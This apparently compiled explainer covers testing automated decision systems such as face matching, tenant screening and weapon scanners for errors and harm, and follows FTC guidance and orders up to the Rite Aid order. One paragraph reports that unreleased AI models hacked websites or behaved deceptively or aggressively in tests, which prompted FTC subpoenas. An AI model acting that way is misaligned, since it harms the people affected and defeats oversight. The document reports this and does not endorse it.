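# Testing AI and Automated Decision Systems for Errors and Harm Before Deployment

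## What is an automated decision system, and what counts as an error or a harm?

An automated decision system is software whose output decides, or helps to decide, how an organisation treats a person. Companies use them to approve loans, screen applicants for flats and jobs, allot medical help and pick out suspected shoplifters. Pre-deployment testing means measuring a system's errors and their consequences before the system affects real people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, set out its most detailed testing requirements in an order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face matching to look for shoplifters.

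### What the term covers

The most familiar example of an automated decision system is the credit score, a number computed from a person's borrowing record. Lenders use it to accept or refuse an application or to set the interest rate. A tenant-screening tool gathers credit, court and eviction records about a person applying to rent a flat and sends the landlord a score or a recommendation. A face-matching system in a shop compares each visitor's face with a watchlist of photographs of people the shop wants to stop, and alerts staff when two faces are similar enough. The last two count as automated decision systems because they help a person decide, even though the landlord or the staff can ignore the result.

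US lawmakers have defined the term about as broadly. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that never became law, covered any "computational process" that makes a decision affecting consumers or helps a human make one (Aspen Digital, *Lineage Entries*). *What's in a name?*, a survey of legal definitions by the US privacy group EPIC, includes a Washington State bill that covers even tools that only produce scores, predictions or recommended actions.

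Neither wording requires machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness, distinguishes three types of automation. In the first, software applies rules people wrote by hand, such as a filter that rejects every job applicant without a stated qualification. In the second, software learns to imitate past human judgments, as an automatic essay grader does. In the third, software searches data for patterns, as when a lender grants credit according to how similar borrowers repaid.

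For testing, automated decision systems should include those that follow hand-written rules, because these rules go wrong in the software as well as in the policy. Programmers mistranslate a policy into code, or settle its ambiguities themselves. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-provided carer. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered that a certain person had none, because the person was an amputee. Some privacy lawyers would leave hand-written rules out of the definition, on the view that the software only executes a decision people made earlier. *Automated decision making or automated decision execution*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives the example of a website that declines every payment card issued outside the United States. That distinction may be sensible for working out which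 legal duties apply.

The company that builds a system is its developer, and the organisation that uses it on people is its deployer. At Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, the developer is the Australian firm Vix Vizion and the deployers are the individual shops, according to the group's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The deployer controls much of what determines the error rate, such as where the cameras hang, whose photographs go on the watchlist and who checks the alerts. A developer's good test result therefore applies only partly to the system in use. College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), guidance for British police forces, treats public test results as a starting point and advises forces to measure their own system on realistic data.

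### The four outcomes

Most of these systems produce a score, then flag, reject or accept a person when the score passes a threshold. Foodstuffs North Island raised its face-matching threshold from 90% to 93% after its evaluator and the privacy regulator recommended an increase. The company calls this threshold an "accuracy level", but it is the minimum similarity that triggers an alert, not the share of alerts that are correct.

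Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US forensic-science standards body, explains that lowering the threshold for a face match catches more of the people on the watchlist but produces more false alerts, and raising it does the reverse.

An output is correct if it matches the ground truth, the independently established correct answer. In face matching, the ground truth is whether the two pictures show the same person. In lending, it is whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, which a lender never learns about the people it refuses. The base rate is the share of a population that actually has the trait the system looks for.

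Suppose 1,000,000 shoppers pass a camera and 100 of them are on the watchlist, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the system catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | On the watchlist (100 people) | Not on the watchlist (999,900 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alert** | True positive: 90 | False positive: about 1,000 |
| **No alert** | False negative: 10 | True negative: about 998,900 |

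A false positive flags a person whom the system should not have flagged, and a false negative misses a person whom it should have. (In lending, where the system looks for people who will default, a false positive is the refusal of someone who would have repaid.)

Staff in this example receive about 1,090 alerts, of which about 1,000, or 92%, flag the wrong person. The supplier can truthfully call the system "99.9% accurate" on innocent shoppers because that figure is a share of all innocent shoppers, not of alerts. Innocent shoppers outnumber listed ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a 0.1% error rate among them produces far more false alerts than the 90 correct alerts. With these error rates, false alerts outnumber correct ones whenever fewer than about one shopper in 900 is on the list. If one in 100 were on the list, only about a tenth of the same software's alerts would be wrong.

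Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,000,000 outcomes that are right, is no better a guide. Here it is 99.9%, but a camera that was switched off would score 99.99%, because it would be wrong only about the 100 people it missed.

The 0.1% false alert rate in the example is a realistic ceiling. The College of Policing puts the acceptable rate at 0.1% or less in most deployments, and good current software does better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a product that British police have considered, using video of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London in 2022. With a watchlist of 18,000 faces and a threshold of 55, the software caught 89% of listed people and wrongly flagged about 1 in 5,700 of the others. In the invented crowd, that would give 89 correct alerts and about 175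 false ones, so two alerts in three would still be wrong. With a watchlist of 1,800, the false alert rate fell to about 1 in 57,000. If the same 100 listed people came in, roughly one alert in six would be wrong.

Results from live use are also better than the invented example. A 2024 trial in 25 Foodstuffs supermarkets in New Zealand produced 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*. About 31% of alerts were unconfirmed, from nearly 226 million face scans (many of them repeat scans of the same person). Police in Essex, England, did better still, with one false alert out of 61, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). Whether most alerts are wrong depends on the base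 rate and the false positive rate together, so a deployer has to estimate both.

The Essex article also gives an overall accuracy of 99.9997%. Since 60 correct out of 61 is 98.4%, the larger figure must come from counting the many passers-by who rightly set off no alert. Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, advertises a "99.98 per cent accuracy rate" for its face matching, which could mean two very different things. If 0.02% of innocent shoppers set off an alert, a million of them produce 200 false alerts. If 0.02% of alerts are wrong, false alerts are very rare. Neither reading shows how many listed people the cameras miss. OSAC says it is incorrect to describe such a system by a single accuracy figure and asks for both error rates.

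OSAC also argues that critics focus too much on the alerts and ignore the huge number of people whom the system correctly leaves alone. This is right for comparing two products, because the error rates depend on the software and its settings, while the number of false alerts also grows with the number of people scanned. But a guard who receives an alert and the shopper in front of him both need to know how likely that alert is to be wrong. A guard who mistakes a 0.1% false positive rate for that probability will trust alerts far too much.

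### When an error harms someone, and when a correct output does

An error is a mismatch between an output and the ground truth. A harm is a bad consequence for a person, and it can occur without a software error. In January 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in south London told Warren Rajah to leave and confiscated his shopping. The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error* reports that a listed offender was in the shop at the same time and staff approached the wrong man. Facewatch, the supplier, said Rajah was not in its database and had set off no alert, which makes him a true negative in the table above.

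In August, staff at another London branch also wrongly challenged a customer, Matt Arnold. Facewatch said its technology was "not at fault", and Sainsbury's blamed "human error" and suspended the system at that shop, according to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*. The software may well have worked correctly, but that makes little difference to the customer. The National Physical Laboratory tested only the algorithm, not the human check of alerts, so a test like theirs could not have predicted either incident. OSAC treats the accuracy of a deployment as the combined result of the technology and the people who act on it, and recommends measuring both. More customers could be affected as the system expands. By July 2026 it was live in 55 Sainsbury's shops, with up to 150 more due before Christmas, according to Retail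 Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026).

A correct output can also do harm if it is based on bad information or used unfairly. A camera may correctly match a shopper to a watchlist entry that an employee should never have made. A tenant-screening tool may accurately report an eviction case that the tenant won. Foodstuffs North Island forbids its shops to put anyone under 18 on a watchlist, which makes sense only if an accurate match to a child could be harmful.

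How much harm an error does depends on what happens next. Under the Foodstuffs procedure, two trained employees must confirm each match before anyone acts on it, so a false alert that they reject does the shopper no harm. In a shop where a guard acts at once, the same alert may end in a public accusation. If the watchlist holds missing people, a false alert might lead to a kind question. A false alert can also harm the person on the watchlist because, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, it may log them as present in a place where they never were.

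Human checks reduce harm only when people carry them out. Mary Sagen, a critic of the New Zealand trial, reviewed the regulator's inquiry report in a guest post, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. She notes up to 13 cases in which the check failed and 104 more in which the shops' records were incomplete or unclear, and she counts all 117 as potential failures. The 104 gaps in the records don't establish that staff approached the wrong person, but they mean that nobody can give a reliable figure for how often that happened.

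### What an average can hide

If a tenth of the million shoppers in the earlier example belong to a minority, the system could wrongly flag 0.05% of the majority and 0.55% of the minority and still average 0.1%. About 450 of the 900,000 majority shoppers and 550 of the 100,000 minority shoppers would receive false alerts, so an innocent member of the minority would be eleven times as likely to be flagged. Errors affecting a smaller group change the average less. Disaggregated evaluation shows this difference by reporting results for each group separately, and there are several competing measures for comparing the groups.

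Real systems show such gaps at some settings. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has acknowledged that facial recognition cameras are more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than white people, and women than men, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems*. OSAC objects to general statements of this kind because algorithms differ so much. The British laboratory test suggests that the threshold matters too. At a threshold of 50, the National Physical Laboratory found differences in false alert rates between groups that were too large to be put down to chance, and the worst-affected group's rate was above 1 in 1,000. At 55, it classed the same software as equitable, but on little evidence, since only three volunteers set off a false alert even against a watchlist of 180,000 faces. None of the three was white, which could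 easily be chance.

### Before launch and after

Testing before launch can catch errors before they harm anyone. It also lets testers count some errors that are hidden once the system is live. When a facial recognition system is in use, for example, no one knows how many people on the watchlist walked past the camera without triggering an alert. To measure these misses, testers add volunteers' photographs to the watchlist and send the volunteers past the camera a known number of times. False positives are also hard to count in live use, because an employee may reject a correct alert.

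Some faults can be found without a trial. According to Sagen, the New Zealand regulator found that Foodstuffs should have checked its watchlists for low-quality images before the trial began, and named that omission as one of four factors in a serious misidentification. But records from the shops were the natural place to find out whether busy staff would follow the two-person check month after month.

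Monitoring after launch is also the only way to notice drift, a change in the people, data or surroundings that makes earlier test results unreliable. In the London test, for example, the share of people on the watchlist that the software caught ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist, so a shop that tests with 1,800 faces and lets the list grow to 18,000 should expect about ten times as many, even if the software hasn't changed.

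## What does the FTC expect companies to test, and does the expectation still stand?

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the agency's main consumer protection law, prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices but does not mention testing. Over about ten years of advice and settlements, the FTC developed an expectation that companies test automated decision systems. It has abandoned part of that expectation since 2025. A company must still have evidence for its claims about its system's performance, but the FTC no longer brings a case merely because a system's results burden one protected group, such as a race or sex, more than another.

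### How Section 5 leads to testing

The FTC's *Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI* (2021) summarises the three-part test for unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Suppose a tenant-screening tool sometimes gives an applicant the criminal record of someone else with the same name. Losing a flat is a substantial injury. The applicant can't reasonably avoid it, because she doesn't choose the tool and may not know that the landlord uses one. Landlords benefit from screening, but not from the mix-ups. If a simple trial on applicants with known records would have exposed the fault, the developer can hardly argue that the benefit required the injury. So testing affects whether a practice is unfair,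 even though the three-part test doesn't mention it.

A deceptive practice is a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC objects both to false claims and to claims that a company made without adequate evidence at the time. For a claim such as "98% accurate", that evidence is test results. The rule also covers statements to business customers, so it protects deployers that buy a developer's product.

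Deception law requires testing only to support claims a company makes, such as an advertised accuracy figure. The FTC can also bring unfairness cases against companies that advertise nothing, but it then has to show that consumers were injured or were likely to be.

### The advice from 2016 to 2025

The FTC's 2016 report *Big Data: A Tool for Inclusion or Exclusion?* warned companies that analysing large data sets can produce biased or otherwise harmful results. Smith (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms*, drew four questions from it for anyone who runs an algorithm. How representative are the data? Does the model account for biases? How accurate are its predictions? Does relying on it raise ethical or fairness concerns? These questions are sensible, but they don't specify how to test a system or what result would be good enough.

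An April 2020 post by Andrew Smith, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, which brings cases of this kind, was more specific. He advised companies to test an algorithm rigorously before using it and periodically afterwards, to make sure it had no disparate impact. Under the legal theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification.

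Smith also described how the FTC examined an algorithm. It looked at the inputs, for example whether the model used ethnicity or a proxy for it, such as a person's census tract. Whatever the inputs, it then looked at the outcomes, such as the price each group paid for credit. If one group did worse, the FTC reviewed the company's reason for using the model and considered whether a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same results. A company that checks only its inputs can miss worse outcomes for one group. Smith gave the example of a lender that bases decisions on postcode, which can disadvantage an ethnic group even if the model has no data on ethnicity.

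On accuracy, Smith pointed to the lending laws, which encourage systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To meet that standard, a lender builds its model from data on real applicants, both creditworthy and not, from a reasonably recent period, and validates it with accepted statistical methods. It then revalidates the model periodically and adjusts it if its predictions have become less accurate, which guards against drift. Smith also suggested that companies consider using outside testers. He noted that outside researchers had discovered that an algorithm meant to direct medical help to the sickest patients was favouring healthier white patients over sicker Black ones.

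A year later, when Rebecca Kelly Slaughter was acting chair, FTC staff repeated the advice to test before use and periodically afterwards, but on a broader legal basis. Smith had tied his lending example to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which applies only to credit. In their April 2021 post, the staff wrote that selling or using a racially biased algorithm could violate Section 5, which applies to nearly all businesses. *FTC Outlines Approach to Discrimination in AI and Foreshadows Potential Enforcement*, a note from the law firm Wiley, pointed out that this would cover even decisions about who sees an advertisement. The staff also advised companies missing data on some populations to try to improve the data or design the model to allow for the gaps, and to limit where or how they use the model if shortcomings remain.

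In May 2023, when Lina Khan was chair, the Commission addressed biometric information, which includes images of faces, in Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya's *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act*. The statement covers six practices that could bring sanctions, according to Biometric Update's *US FTC posts 6-point biometrics policy to protect consumers*. One is collecting or using biometric data secretly or in ways people wouldn't expect. The other five are failures to act, including failing to assess foreseeable harm before collecting the data and failing to monitor the technology once it is in use.

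FTC staff published the last document, *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025), on 3 January, 17 days before the change of administration. It advised developers of AI models to look for and reduce harm that their products might do, both before launch and while in use. This included harm from the way people use a model to make decisions about consumers, so the advice goes beyond measuring error rates. The main example was Rite Aid, which the FTC had accused of failing to take reasonable steps to test its face matching before launch or to monitor it afterwards.

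None of these five documents binds a company. CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers* explains that the FTC can make binding regulations through a public process, whereas a policy statement only describes how officials intend to apply existing law. A staff post has even less weight because the commissioners haven't voted on it. Companies still had good reason to read them. Smith oversaw the lawyers who investigated companies, so his description of how they did it was useful to anyone who wanted to avoid an investigation.

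### Performance claims without the tests to support them

The FTC's settlements carry more weight than its advice because a company that violates a final order can face civil penalties. Three settlements concern claims about how well an automated system performs.

IntelliVision, a Californian developer, advertised face-matching software with "zero gender or racial bias" and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. Home security products used the software to let residents in by scanning their faces. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* (2024), the company had no tests to support its claim about bias, and public test results contradicted it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, had tested IntelliVision's algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023 and found that their error rates differed by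 sex and by region of birth. IntelliVision had also told potential customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market, but in December 2023 its algorithms were outside the laboratory's top 100 for false non-matches, in which software fails to recognise the right person. The "millions" of faces in the training data were images of about 100,000 people, plus variants that the company had generated from them.

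IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's 20-year order bars it from claiming that its software is accurate, effective or unbiased unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. Qualified people must carry out and evaluate the testing objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate. The company must record the methods, dates and results, as well as anything that contradicts the results. It must also record how many images the tests used and how many different people appeared in them, which would reveal a test set that, like the training set, consisted largely of variants of the same faces. The order sets no minimum sample size or maximum error rate, and it requires no testing if IntelliVision stops making such claims.

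The commissioners approved the case unanimously, but they did not settle what "unbiased" means. Ferguson (2024), in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that equal false positive and false negative rates are only one possible definition. Others might judge bias by whether the developers intended to discriminate, how hard they tried to avoid artificial disparities, or whether a disparity reflects a real difference between groups. He supported the charge because IntelliVision had not defined the word, and a seller that uses an ambiguous word must have evidence for every meaning a reasonable customer might give it, including equal error rates. His reasoning matters more now that he chairs the FTC. A developer that advertises "no bias" without defining it needs a disaggregated evaluation, even if no law requires equal error rates across groups.

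Evolv's walk-through weapon scanners are in more than 800 US schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely promised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the students without weapons set off the scanner, a school with 1,000 students would have about 500 false alarms each morning. Evolv advertised good detection and few false alarms together, so it needed evidence of both at the same sensitivity setting.

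Evolv had a test report that it described as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's concurring statement on Evolv (2024), the complaint alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and had worked with the testers to remove negative findings from the report. An outside tester's name on a report doesn't guarantee independence, so a buyer should also ask who designed the test and whether the supplier could change the report.

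The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires Evolv to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about detection, false alarms, staffing costs or test results. It also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts without further payments, but no refund. Schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying did not qualify, presumably because they had seen how the scanners performed. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the part of the FTC Act used in this case allows only orders about future conduct. Ferguson thought that even the right to cancel was at the very edge of the agency's authority. A school that buys an untested scanner may therefore get little money back if it doesn't work.

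Workado advertised its detector, which estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text, as 98% accurate across many kinds of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind the detector was built to classify academic writing, but customers used it on marketing copy. On AI-generated text that wasn't academic, it was right about 53% of the time.

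An FTC official called the 53% result no better than a coin toss. That may be unfair, because the figure in the published analysis covers only AI-written text. The detector would be better than a coin toss if it almost never mistook human writing for AI, which is the mistake that would matter most to a writer accused of cheating. The FTC's complaint against Workado doesn't depend on the comparison, because the company advertised a figure for one use without evidence that the product performed that well in that use.

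The proposed order required Workado to keep its evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. Workado also had to describe that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim, so that customers could judge it for themselves. The FTC gave the order final approval by 3 votes to 0 under its current leadership, so the demand for evidence still stands after the change of administration.

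### What stands in December 2026

| Source of the expectation | Who must follow it | Current position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 5 | Nearly all US businesses | In force |
| IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado orders | The named company | In force |
| Order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool | Rytr | Set aside in December 2025 |
| Policy statement on biometric information (2023) | No one | Still on the FTC's website in January 2026 |
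| Posts of April 2020 and April 2021 | No one | Partly contradicted by the FTC's statement of August 2026 |
| Staff post of January 2025 | No one | Removed from the FTC's website in August 2025 |

The January 2025 post was one of three AI posts that the FTC took down in the late summer of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. Only the January post was about assessing harm before deployment. The others dealt with consumers' complaints about AI and with models that anyone can download. The agency had already deleted more than 300 posts in March, most from Khan's time as chair. Deleting advice doesn't change the statute it interpreted. A company that launches an untested system and injures its customers can still violate Section 5, but it has less official guidance on how to avoid doing so.

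The FTC made a larger change on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it would stop pursuing disparate-impact and "unfair discrimination" claims, saying it had no statutory authority to bring them, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026). The agency also argued that such claims effectively force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. It also stopped enforcing three existing settlements with car dealers, American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports.

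This removes the FTC's support for much of what Smith recommended in 2020, because his sequence of measuring outcomes by group, reviewing the company's justification and looking for a less discriminatory alternative is a disparate-impact analysis. But as Consumer Finance Monitor points out, the FTC's statement does not override state or local law, so companies may still need these comparisons for other regulators. Section 5 also still covers errors that injure people, such as a false accusation of theft, which harms a shopper whatever her race. It is less clear whether the FTC would now give any weight to a system falsely accusing people of one race more often than another.

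The Rytr case limits the FTC's use of unfairness in a different way. Rytr's tool could write customer reviews, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr gave people the means to deceive others, and that the service was unfair because it had little or no legitimate use. The company accepted an order that banned it from offering the review-writing feature. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review past orders and seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Five months later the FTC set the Rytr order aside.

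Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* describes the commissioners' reasons. On the charge of helping others to deceive, they found that the complaint did not allege that Rytr had deceived anyone itself, that its tool was inherently deceptive, or that the company knew of deceptive uses. On unfairness, they found no evidence that the tool had caused substantial injury or was likely to. They also argued that almost any tool has both legal and illegal uses.

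Rytr concerned misuse by customers, whereas most of the testing discussed here looks for errors in the system itself. The decision therefore doesn't rule out a case against a company whose screening tool wrongly turns people away. But it suggests that the present commissioners would reject a complaint that a system was untested and might cause harm, unless the FTC could also show that substantial injury was likely. Test results could supply that evidence, so this approach may make a company that never tested harder to pursue and could discourage testing.

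DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC has reduced enforcement over what AI products can do but still brings deception cases over false statements about them. The FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026 that is consistent with this approach. Under the proposal, a wrong output would not necessarily be a violation, but misstating how often outputs are wrong could be deceptive.

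The largest current investigation is of developers of general-purpose AI models. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, covered documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). They followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. Its spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, and the investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

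In the demands, the FTC doesn't accuse either company of breaking the law or require anyone else to test. It asked for both marketing materials and safety records, which would suit a deception case, where the FTC compares what a company told its customers with what it knew from its own tests. Curi reports that Ferguson has also said companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. That is close to the staff advice that the FTC deleted in 2025, although he hasn't turned it into a rule.

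### Whether companies had fair notice

A company could fairly object that it has never had a rule to follow, because the FTC did not issue a regulation on testing automated decision systems. It published posts and made settlements, and it has since deleted or reversed several of them. A settlement binds one company, and because that company agrees to it, no judge has to decide whether the FTC interpreted Section 5 correctly. The public can comment on a proposed settlement, but Workado's drew two comments. In its January 2025 post, the FTC urged companies to protect the public "before their tools become a future FTC case study", which in effect told them to work out their duties from other companies' cases. The FTC itself is now sceptical of such guidance. Its *Rescission of Policy Statement*, which withdrew a 2021 statement on health apps in September 2026, lists avoiding unnecessary guidance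 among its reasons.

The usual reply is that the duty comes from the statute and the advice only explained it, which is convincing for deception. The FTC said in 1984 that it expects companies to have evidence before they make a claim. Workado could tell without a regulation whether it had tested its detector on the kind of text its customers submitted. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that what counts as enough evidence for an AI product is less settled. Having almost none, however, is clearly not enough. The consequences of a first settlement can also be mild. The orders against IntelliVision and Workado include no fine, and Workado would face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation only if it broke the final order, which sets out its duties in writing.

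The objection is stronger for unfairness. A shop that wants to use face matching cannot learn from the three-part test how many faces to try, what false positive rate is acceptable or how often to recheck the system. The deleted advice also lacked those details, but it did at least direct companies to measure before launch and keep measuring afterwards. A later commission could return to the older reading of Section 5, since the August 2026 statement is only a policy statement and is as easy to withdraw as the one on health apps. The FTC's order against Rite Aid is the closest it has come to a detailed specification, but the order binds only Rite Aid.

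## What testing did the FTC order Rite Aid to carry out?

The FTC ordered Rite Aid to test any biometric surveillance system before using it on shoppers and at least once a year afterwards. The tests must reproduce real conditions, measure the error rate against independent evidence, find the causes of errors, and compare error rates between groups of people. The FTC had alleged that the company matched shoppers' faces against a watchlist for almost eight years without finding out how often the matches were wrong.

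### What the FTC alleged

Rite Aid used face matching in hundreds of shops from October 2012 to July 2020, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. The FTC's complaint (2023) described how the system worked. Staff added photographs of people they suspected of crimes to a watchlist, which grew to at least tens of thousands of entries. Cameras photographed people as they came in, and the software gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold, employees received an alert on their phones. The alert usually showed both pictures and an instruction but not the score, so staff couldn't tell a strong match from a borderline one. The most common instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

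Rite Aid bought the software from two suppliers in turn. In its contract, the first supplier made no promises about accuracy and took no responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid didn't ask whether anyone had tested the product. It ran a pilot in a few shops but did not measure how many alerts were wrong. When it changed suppliers, it again asked for no test results, although by then it knew or should have known that false alerts were common. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the system listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

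The photographs were often poor. Rite Aid's rules required even lighting and a face without glasses, turned straight to the camera. But an employee told the supplier that most images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many thefts happened at night, when the pictures were worst. The company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". One photograph, which carried an instruction to contact the police, caused dozens of false alerts on the day staff uploaded it.

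In one five-day period, the system produced over 900 alerts for a single watchlist entry, in more than 130 shops across the United States. Staff asked some of the shoppers it flagged to leave. Staff in the Bronx added another photograph in May 2020. By July it had set off over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of those alerts. Every recorded outcome was "bad match", but the photograph stayed on the list.

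Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 5,000 alerts occurred over 100 miles from the store that had added the photograph to the watchlist. More than 2,000 came so soon after a distant alert for the same entry that one person could not plausibly have caused both. Counting these alerts requires only the time, place and watchlist entry of each one, so Rite Aid could have noticed the problem from its own records without a formal test.

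Staff were a weak safeguard. Their one or two hours of training covered how to use the app but not how to compare two faces, and Rite Aid rarely checked that they had attended. When the instruction for an alert was only to observe a shopper or offer customer service, staff recorded asking the person to leave more often than they recorded observing. Company policy required staff to call out the listed person's name before asking anyone to leave, but most entries had no name. Staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts, so although the FTC could count thousands of false alerts that employees had reported, it could not say what share of all alerts were false.

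Rite Aid employees searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and her mother missed work because the girl was so distressed. Other shoppers had to leave without the medicines they came for.

Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, according to Morse in *Rite Aid settles FTC complaint on use of AI recognition technology*. The company described the system as a pilot in a limited number of shops, which it had ended before the FTC began investigating. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent, and both accounts of the timing could be true. The number of shops was limited in the sense that it was probably below 300, in a chain of more than 2,000, since the 130 shops that received alerts for one photograph were a majority of those using the system. "Pilot" is a less convincing description because the system was used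 for almost eight years.

### Race, sex and the choice of shops

About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face matching were in other areas. These figures imply that shops in those other areas were about six times as likely to have the system. Reuters reporters visited all 75 Rite Aid shops in Manhattan and central Los Angeles and found the technology in 33, according to Gizmodo Australia. Shops in poorer areas were nearly three times as likely to have it as shops in richer ones. Even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, Black, Asian and Latino shoppers would have been more exposed to its mistakes because it scanned more of them.

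The evidence that the software was also less accurate for some groups is indirect. Rite Aid had never measured error rates by group, so the FTC used the alerts' confidence scores. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false, and they were significantly more common in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in mainly white areas. They were also more common when the watchlist entry had a typically female name. But a shop's location doesn't show the race of the person who set off an alert, and the complaint gives no comparison of scores for Latino areas, although the FTC concludes in it that Latino shoppers were especially likely to be harmed. The FTC said more firmly in its press release that false positives were more likely in Black and Asian communities.

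In one incident, the system matched a Black woman to a photograph of what employees later described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. Alerts normally showed both pictures, so both the software and the human check failed.

### The written assessment before use

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 5 March 2024, lasts 20 years. It bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for security in its shops or online for the first five years, and requires the company to delete the photographs it collected and any algorithms derived from them. The testing rules apply to all automated biometric systems used for security, including those that recognise a voice or a way of walking, and would also apply to face recognition after the ban.

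Provision III.C requires a written assessment before launch and every 12 months after that. Rite Aid must consider what staff, the police or others are likely to do to a person because of a wrong output. It must review any existing test results and judge whether the testers used reliable methods in conditions similar to those in its shops. It must also examine:

- the cameras and other equipment, and whether the developer built the system for a similar purpose
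- the data used to train the software, and how well they represent the shoppers it will scan
- where the shops are and who lives nearby
- how well the company trains and supervises staff
- whether errors are likely to be more common for some groups
- whether people can avoid the system and still use the shop

Only the developer can answer some of these questions, such as what was in the training data. The order therefore requires contracts that oblige suppliers to provide whatever Rite Aid needs for the assessment. A supplier could still refuse to guarantee accuracy, but Rite Aid would have to ask about it before buying a system.

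### The four demands on testing

Provision III.D.7 first requires the company's own tests to "materially replicate" the conditions of actual use, including how cameras capture images and what staff do. A test of the algorithm alone, on clear photographs, would not be enough. For Rite Aid, a realistic test would include night-time pictures and a watchlist as long as the real one. Many of the suspicious alerts occurred far from the shop that had added the photograph, so a trial in one shop with a short local list might have missed them.

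The tests must also measure how often outputs are wrong, including both false positives and false negatives. As part of this, Rite Aid must assess how far it can verify outputs with evidence that doesn't come from another biometric system. The order gives a government identity document as an example. It doesn't strictly exclude an employee's glance at two photographs, but that is much weaker evidence than an identity card.

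Testers must then identify what causes or contributes to the errors. If most false alerts came from photographs taken at night, for instance, the company could stop adding such photographs. The order also requires staff to review the watchlist at least monthly and remove any image linked to two or more wrong outputs. Under this rule, staff would have removed the Bronx photograph if someone had recorded the outcome of each alert, which the order also requires.

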